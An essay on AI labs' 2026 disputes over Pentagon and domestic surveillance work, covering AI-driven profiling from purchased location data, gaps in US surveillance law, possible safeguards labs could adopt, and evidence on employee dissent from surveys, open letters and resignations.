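Removing names from phone location records does little to protect people's privacy. If 50 phones are on a woman's block overnight and 100 are at the school where she works during the day, the chance that any phone besides hers is in both groups is about 0.5%, assuming that where people live is unrelated to where they work. In a 2013 study, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of people in the records of 1.5 million phone users.

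A language model can then write a profile saying that she opposes the government's immigration policy, attended two of the last three protests, may be organizing her colleagues, and has had depression. The model would have inferred some of this. Sauvik Das, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told Bang and Gallagher that language models can infer personality and likely political leanings from such data. Another specialist they interviewed said location data can also reveal that someone talked to a lawyer or reporter.

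Intelligence agencies have always been able to profile a few people. If each profile took an analyst an hour, a million profiles would take about 500 analysts a year, and any of them might object or leak. If a model produced each profile for 10 cents, a million would cost $100,000, and a small team could run the project. David Bader, a computer scientist quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), said that profiling millions of Americans used to be computationally impractical.

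Many of the conclusions would also be wrong. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of one million are planning violence, and a model flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. More than nine in ten people on the list would be innocent, though that might not matter to an agency that wanted to intimidate critics.

### Why American law may not prevent it

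American surveillance law mostly regulates how the government obtains information, and puts fewer limits on how it uses information it already has. In this example, an agency can argue that it never conducts a search, because it buys the first two kinds of records from a willing seller, and Amodei thinks even recording all public conversations would probably be constitutional.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. The case concerned records that the government demanded, not records it bought. A 2022 intelligence report that Bang and Gallagher cite found that agencies treated purchased data as "publicly available information", which they could analyze without a warrant. The report also warned that officials could misuse the data to pry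 into private lives.

Congress has left a similar gap. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, points out that the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 banned bulk collection under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, but agencies can get around the ban by buying data. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts records about how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, and this restriction might cover the teacher's protests, but the act has an exception for authorized law enforcement.

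Anthropic's own limit on purchased data also had a gap, because it would not stop warrantless searches of data the government collects itself. The New York Times reported that the company was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law. EPIC notes that this material includes Americans' communications with foreigners, and that the government claims the right to search for those communications without a warrant.

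Courts might still step in. The majority in *Carpenter* worried about how much a long record of someone's movements reveals, and in 2021 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning against a Baltimore program that photographed the whole city from the air. A judge could decide that combining lawfully obtained records can itself be a search. But someone has to sue, and the teacher is unlikely to learn that her profile exists.

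### Facial recognition in Britain

Courts can limit how a democracy uses AI on its own citizens, as one did in Britain. From 2017, South Wales Police tested cameras that compare the faces of passersby with a watchlist, and may have scanned about 500,000 faces in two years. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found the use unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to point the cameras.

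Police forces then wrote more detailed policies and kept using facial recognition. They scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, according to a count by The Guardian and Liberty Investigates. AI clearly plays a role here, because the software does the matching. The court imposed clearer rules, as the premise predicts, but it did not make the technology rare, and Parliament had passed no law specifically about it as of 2024.

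Palantir, which supplies ICE, also holds contracts with Britain's health service and defense ministry, according to *‘Domestic Terrorism’* (Ahmed, 2026). Those contracts are not evidence that British officials have used Palantir's software against citizens.

### Whether democracies are still better than the alternative

People who favor defense work can accept all of these cases and still defend the weaker premise that democracies abuse power but do so much less than autocracies. This is close to Amodei's view.

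As a hypothetical example, suppose that democracies have a 90% chance of prevailing if labs arm them and a 50% chance otherwise, and that the only good outcome is one in which a free society prevails and stays free. Arming them is better unless it creates more than about a 44% chance that a victorious democracy becomes a dictatorship. If the labs' help raises the chance of prevailing only from 50% to 55%, that threshold falls to about 9%. The argument therefore needs a large military benefit as well as a bad enemy.

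The comparison also justifies much less than its supporters sometimes claim. In *AI vs. the pentagon*, Jasmine Sun (2026) objects that restricting AI to "democratic" countries, a crude category, does not make their uses of it just. Profiling a teacher in Minneapolis, for example, does not deter China. The comparison can support intelligence work on foreign armies, but it gives no reason to help an agency search Americans' browsing history.

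A lab that took this position seriously would have to separate its customers by what they use AI for. It could supply foreign intelligence and cyber defense while refusing domestic enforcement, and it would have to impose the same rule on resellers such as Palantir. An employee could choose projects the same way. Both would also need to decide in advance what would make a government too undemocratic to support, such as defying a final court ruling or refusing to leave office after an election. Otherwise they could keep justifying the work by saying that China is worse, however bad their own government became.

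This defense would be much weaker if there were evidence that an agency routinely passed tools it had bought for foreign use to domestic enforcement, because a lab could then no longer supply tools for foreign use without also supplying them for domestic use. Evidence that the military benefit was small would also count heavily against it.

### Support only with enforceable limits

Another response is to help a democracy only under terms that hold even when officials want to break them. This requires little trust in the government, which makes it attractive after 2026. The terms have to be enforceable because officials may ignore a warning. If the testimony in Oregon is typical, ICE officers used ELITE in roughly the way Palantir's manual warned against.

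A limit is enforceable only if its wording is clear, violations can be detected and somebody can act on them. In the teacher's case, the contract would have to forbid using purchased data to profile people without individual suspicion. The agency would have to keep records of its queries, and an inspector with security clearance would need access to them. The lab would need the right to suspend service, and its resellers would have to accept the same terms.

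By this standard, a lab should turn down a contract that merely says a model "should not" do something. An employee who can't read the contract could ask managers to say who would learn of a violation and what that person could do about it. If nobody can answer, the employee has little reason to rely on the limit. In March, Wyden wrote to Anthropic and three of its rivals with a similar question, asking whether they forbid government customers to analyze commercial location and browsing data.

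But the government can refuse these terms. It replaced Anthropic's model with competitors' models, although it accepted OpenAI's written limit on tracking Americans with purchased data. If no agency will sign terms that an outsider can check, a lab that insists on them will do no such work, and it should say so plainly instead of settling for weaker terms. The idea would fail more completely if a lab had all of these rights, found a serious violation, and still could not stop it, but nobody has reported a case that tests this.

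### Changing the law first

Unlike contract limits, which bind one company, a law binds all of them. Amodei supports new civil liberties legislation and is open to a constitutional amendment against AI-powered abuses. Waiting for legislation also fits Altman's view that elected governments should decide.

Congress's record so far is discouraging. In April 2024 the House passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. Anthropic noted in February 2026 that such purchases had drawn opposition from both parties. A constitutional amendment is much harder to pass, since it needs two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states, and Amodei thinks powerful AI could be only one or two years away.

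A lab that followed this approach would withhold bulk analysis of domestic data until Congress set rules for it, even when government lawyers said it was legal. Meanwhile, the lab could continue foreign intelligence work. It would also lobby for the rules and make sure that the trade groups and campaign funds it supports weren't opposing them. Employees could decline to build the disputed features until the law was settled, which would be a smaller sacrifice than resigning.

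New laws may not be enough, judging by ELITE. The government never published the privacy assessment that the law already required, and DHS avoided stricter AI rules by deciding for itself how to categorize the tool. A new law would work better if it gave someone outside the agency the power to categorize tools, inspect them and order them shut off. It should also let people sue without first proving that a secret profile exists.

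If Congress banned agencies from buying data from brokers and they kept doing it under another name without consequences, a lab would have little reason to keep treating the law as sufficient protection. If agencies responded to the ban by canceling their contracts with brokers, that would be good evidence that the law is sufficient.

### Supporting a coalition instead of one government

A lab could also be loyal to a group of democracies, so that its support didn't depend on who won the last US election. Amodei's proposed coalition could serve this purpose, because his June 2026 version requires members to reject AI-powered repression. A country that broke the rule would lose access to the group's chips, models or intelligence until it stopped.

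To put this into practice, a lab would have to offer its models to several democracies on the same terms and let a body that no single government controls decide when to suspend a member. The lab would have to carry out that decision even against its own government. Employees could judge the arrangement by whether the coalition could realistically cut off the United States.

At present the arrangement could not restrain the United States. The leading American labs have most of their computers and much of their revenue there, and the government has threatened to use the Defense Production Act against a supplier that refused it. Smaller members could protest, but they need American technology more than the United States needs them. The arrangement might work much better on a country such as Britain.

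Even smaller members of democratic alliances can abuse surveillance tools. Poland belonged to both NATO and the European Union when its authorities used Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone, against opposition figures, including Krzysztof Brejza, a senator who ran the opposition's 2019 election campaign. Voters removed the government in 2023, and the next prosecutor general reported that the authorities had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some of them were presumably ordinary criminal suspects. Pegasus isn't an AI system, but the case shows that membership in these alliances didn't prevent the abuse, and that an election did more to expose it.

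A coalition also needs rules that protect foreigners. If each country only promises not to spy on its own citizens, Britain could profile Americans, the United States could profile Britons, and the two could exchange the results. Anthropic's limit has this gap. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that liberal democracies should oppose mass surveillance in general, though another thought such critics ignored the hard tradeoffs the company faced. In a coalition, the first commenter's objection is practical as well as moral, because the limit would not protect Americans either.

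The coalition idea would lose most of its appeal if its strongest member broke the rules even once and kept its access. Until some group of governments can prevent that, a lab that says it supports "democracies" is in practice supporting whichever government can compel it.

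## What surveys, letters and resignations show about staff opinion

Most employees of the frontier labs stayed in their jobs through the disputes of 2026 and signed no public protest. The national security arguments may have persuaded them, but surveys from 2020 and 2021, before the labs began making those arguments, suggest that most people in the industry already had no strong objection to military work.

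### Surveys from before the turn to defense

The Maven protest gave the impression of a deep rift between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) investigated whether the rift existed in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In the spring of 2020, they emailed a random sample of about 4,000 people in six American metropolitan areas who listed AI skills on LinkedIn and worked at companies with many such employees.

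According to CSET, 38% of respondents felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40% were neutral, and fewer than a quarter were negative. Only 7% were extremely negative.

In an experiment within the survey, the researchers described an imaginary Pentagon project and varied whether its purpose was back-office work, humanitarian relief or improving battlefield performance. People were more willing to work on humanitarian relief than on either of the others. The result for back-office work is a little surprising, since that work seems harmless. It suggests that people wanted a project to do some good, and that telling staff a contract covers only logistics may reassure them without making them keen. Around 40% said that a defensive purpose, or stronger commitments to safety and privacy, would make them more willing.

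Respondents thought the best reasons to take Pentagon work were interesting research and the chance to do good. The idea of influencing the Pentagon from inside appealed mainly to those who already felt positive about such work. The most common reasons for refusing were discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the technology and fear of causing harm.

Only a minority of survey respondents trusted the US government or military to develop AI in the public interest. Respondents put the most trust in their own employers and in universities. These results are in tension with Altman's argument for deferring to elected governments, although the survey asked about developing AI, not using it.

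People who had worked on Pentagon projects were more positive than people who had not. Doing the work may have changed their minds, or people who already approved of it may have been more likely to take it.

The survey's main weakness is that only 160 people, or 4% of those invited, answered. If people who disliked Pentagon work were half as likely to reply as everyone else, a 22% negative share among respondents would correspond to about 36% across the industry. Aiken and colleagues tried an invitation that didn't mention defense, and the response rate didn't discernibly change. This is some evidence that opponents weren't less likely to reply, but they acknowledged that respondents might still have had different views from nonrespondents.

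In 2021 RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers, with an even lower response rate of 1.1%, and CSET later compared the two surveys. In RAND's, 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, and AI that recommends lethal force for a person to approve also caused significant concern. The engineers were overwhelmingly comfortable with uses that were protective or away from the battlefield, including intercepting unmanned weapons, which is close to what OpenAI later agreed to do with Anduril. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported similar views among academic and industry researchers, who overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military applications, particularly logistics.

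Autonomous killing, one of the two uses that staff protested against in 2026, had been unpopular for at least five years, while many other military uses had been acceptable for just as long. The arguments made since 2024 may have turned some neutral people into supporters, but these surveys are too old to show it, and they didn't separate out people who worried about catastrophic risk. To detect a change, someone would have to ask lab staff the same questions now.

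### What the 2026 letters asked for

In the last days of February 2026, as Anthropic's deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI circulated an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people autonomously without human oversight, the same two limits Anthropic had set.

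Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes the reasoning in the workers' letter. The signers thought the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood. A company might hold out if it expected its competitor to do the same, and the letter showed each company that some of its competitor's staff wanted to hold out. But the signers could not commit their executives to doing so. The letter had just over 200 signatures on the evening of February 26, and OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal the next day.

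The organizers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They verified that signers worked at Google or OpenAI but let them remain anonymous. Engadget reported in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* that about half of the signers, then a little over 450, had chosen anonymity. Outsiders therefore have to take the organizers' word for a large share of the signatures.

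The letter had 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI on February 28, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Nolan reported a total of nearly 900 by March 10, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put it at almost a thousand.

More than 30 employees of the same two companies, including Jeff Dean, also signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. They filed it hours after Anthropic sued on March 9. Employees also filed in the Washington case in March and April, "in their personal capacities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

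The employees made a national security argument of their own. Nolan quotes their warning that punishing a leading American AI company would affect the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness". Some of them may believe strongly in competing with China, or their lawyers may have thought the argument would persuade judges. Either way, supporting Anthropic in court did not mean opposing defense work. Former secretaries of the military services and retired senior officers also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

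Seven worker organizations took a harder line in a joint letter on February 27 (Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, 2026). They included the Alphabet Workers Union, a British union branch for Google DeepMind staff, and No Azure for Apartheid, which campaigns against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military. The groups defended Anthropic's two limits but also told Google, Microsoft and Amazon to "reject the Pentagon's advances" and to disclose their contracts with immigration agencies. They did not want their labor used for "mass surveillance, weaponry, and war". A company could satisfy the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" while planning ordinary airstrikes for the Pentagon, as long as a person approved each target, but it would not satisfy these groups.

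Futurism reported that the coalition represented more than 700,000 workers. That figure is the groups' total membership, not the number of people who signed the letter. Most of those members presumably belong to the Communications Workers of America, a large union whose members mostly work outside the AI industry.

The Alphabet Workers Union said many members worried that Google would give in to the Pentagon, and it said only a strong union could prevent this. Turner had instead hoped that one senior scientist would influence the company. Neither approach had worked by the time Google signed its agreement two months later.

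A letter's wording is only a rough guide to what its signers think. Someone who opposes all military work might sign a letter about two limits because it is the only one available. Organizers also have reason to keep their demands narrow to attract more signers. People also sign letters that go further than they would, as Turner did in April.

Even so, the demands had changed since 2018, when Google's employees wanted a policy against building any warfare technology. Some staff may have come to accept that democracies need military AI. Others may have concluded that refusing all military work was no longer realistic once their companies had signed defense contracts.

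### How many people signed

The number of people who signed the letters looks small compared with the companies' total staff. Google had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, according to Lee (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 in 2026, though Axios estimates only that it had fewer than 10,000.

Two petitions on other subjects offer a comparison. In July 2026, more than 4,500 Google workers demanded protections against layoffs (TechSpot, *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*, 2026). The same month, staff at several labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow down AI development if that became necessary. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in October after OpenAI fired them from its safety staff, gives the number of OpenAI employees who signed the statement.

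| Text | Signers | Rough share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Letter against Maven, Google, 2018 | Close to 4,000 | 5% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google, February 28, 2026 | 573 | 0.3% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", OpenAI, February 28, 2026 | 93 | 2% |
| Letter against classified work, Google, April 2026 | Over 600 | 0.3% |
| Petition on layoffs, Google, July 2026 | Over 4,500 | 2% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", OpenAI, July 2026 | 394 | 9% |

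The shares for Google understate how common dissent was among the people who build its AI, because most of the company's employees do work other than developing Gemini, such as selling advertising or running data centers. The fall since 2018 is still large after allowing for growth in the workforce from about 85,000. But employees had weeks to sign the Maven letter, whereas the 573 signatures were counted only days after "We Will Not Be Divided" appeared.

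The layoff petition shows that thousands of Google employees will sign a demand to their managers when their own jobs are at stake. They may care less about the Pentagon, or think that protesting against it is riskier.

At OpenAI, about four times as many people signed "Pacing the Frontier", the statement on slowing AI, as had signed the letter about the Pentagon by February 28. Safety staff who worry mainly about losing control of AI might well care more about slowing it. But signing is much easier when senior leaders have signed too, and Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Amodei among the statement's signers. The difference may therefore reflect how safe people felt signing as much as what they believed.

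### Why most staff signed nothing

Some employees never saw the letters or had no opinion, and some objected in ways outsiders rarely see. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe one successful case of staff pressure. For the rest, there are at least four possible explanations, which someone with the right data could tell apart.

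| Explanation | Anonymous survey of current staff | What people do when they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Most accept the company's reasons, including people with nothing to lose by objecting | They still defend the work |
| Fear | Far more people object than sign letters | They begin to criticize it |
| Financial interest | Objectors say that they stay for the money | They leave soon after they can sell their shares |
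| Objectors left earlier | Few current staff object, and new hires object less than the people they replaced | Former staff are much more critical than current staff |

There is some direct evidence of agreement. Hubinger defended intelligence work in 2024, and an anonymous OpenAI employee described similar views among colleagues in 2026. But the CSET survey suggests that many others may just not mind defense work. Engineers can work at a company with Pentagon contracts without believing that democracies must win an AI race, and counting signatures does not distinguish them from colleagues who believe this.

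The evidence for fear is mixed. About half of those who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" were anonymous, which suggests that many expected trouble if their managers found out. In an October letter, Korbak and two others wrote that their dismissal from OpenAI had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", and that staff could disagree openly until then. One of the three, Jasmine Wang, had publicly asked in March for independent lawyers to analyze the Pentagon contract, and she stayed at OpenAI for months afterward. The letter is therefore evidence of fear at OpenAI in October, but it counts somewhat against the idea that fear kept staff silent during the Pentagon dispute.

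Employees who resign may lose unvested shares, which gives them a strong reason to stay. Money explains less well why so few signed "We Will Not Be Divided", because employees could sign anonymously and keep their jobs and shares as long as the organizers kept their names secret. Fear also seems a weak explanation. About 98% of OpenAI's employees had not signed by February 28, and it seems unlikely that most of them privately objected but distrusted the organizers.

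OpenAI's staff have shown that they can act together. About 700 of its 770 employees signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. Many were loyal to him, but they also had a financial interest in his return because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares. The letter doesn't show how much each motive mattered. Anthropic may soon offer a better test of money's influence, since its shares are now publicly traded. If its employees start to resign or criticize its defense work once they are free to sell, money was probably a major reason they hadn't done so earlier.

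The people most likely to object may also have left before the labs took on much military work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left by that August, four months before the Anduril partnership. They left for other reasons, mainly doubts about how OpenAI was handling those risks, and it is hard to say how many would have opposed defense contracts.

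Few people have publicly given military work as their reason for leaving since then. Nolan knew of at least one OpenAI employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had left over the Pentagon deal by March 10. Turner left Google in June. Kalinowski wanted more deliberation and Turner wanted binding limits, but neither objected to all defense work.

Among those who stayed, Boaz Barak defended the Pentagon deal despite his reservations about military work. When Korbak and his coauthors explained their attachment to the company, they wrote that its mission had been central to their lives and did not mention the Pentagon. Someone who joined a lab to make superintelligence safe may see a defense contract as a side issue, whether or not the arguments for it are good.

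Even a low rate of departures can change staff opinion at a company if it continues for several years. Suppose that 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees object to military work. If half of them leave and only one in ten of their replacements objects, the lab will have 165 objectors. The share of staff who accept the work will have risen from 70% to about 84% without anyone changing their mind.
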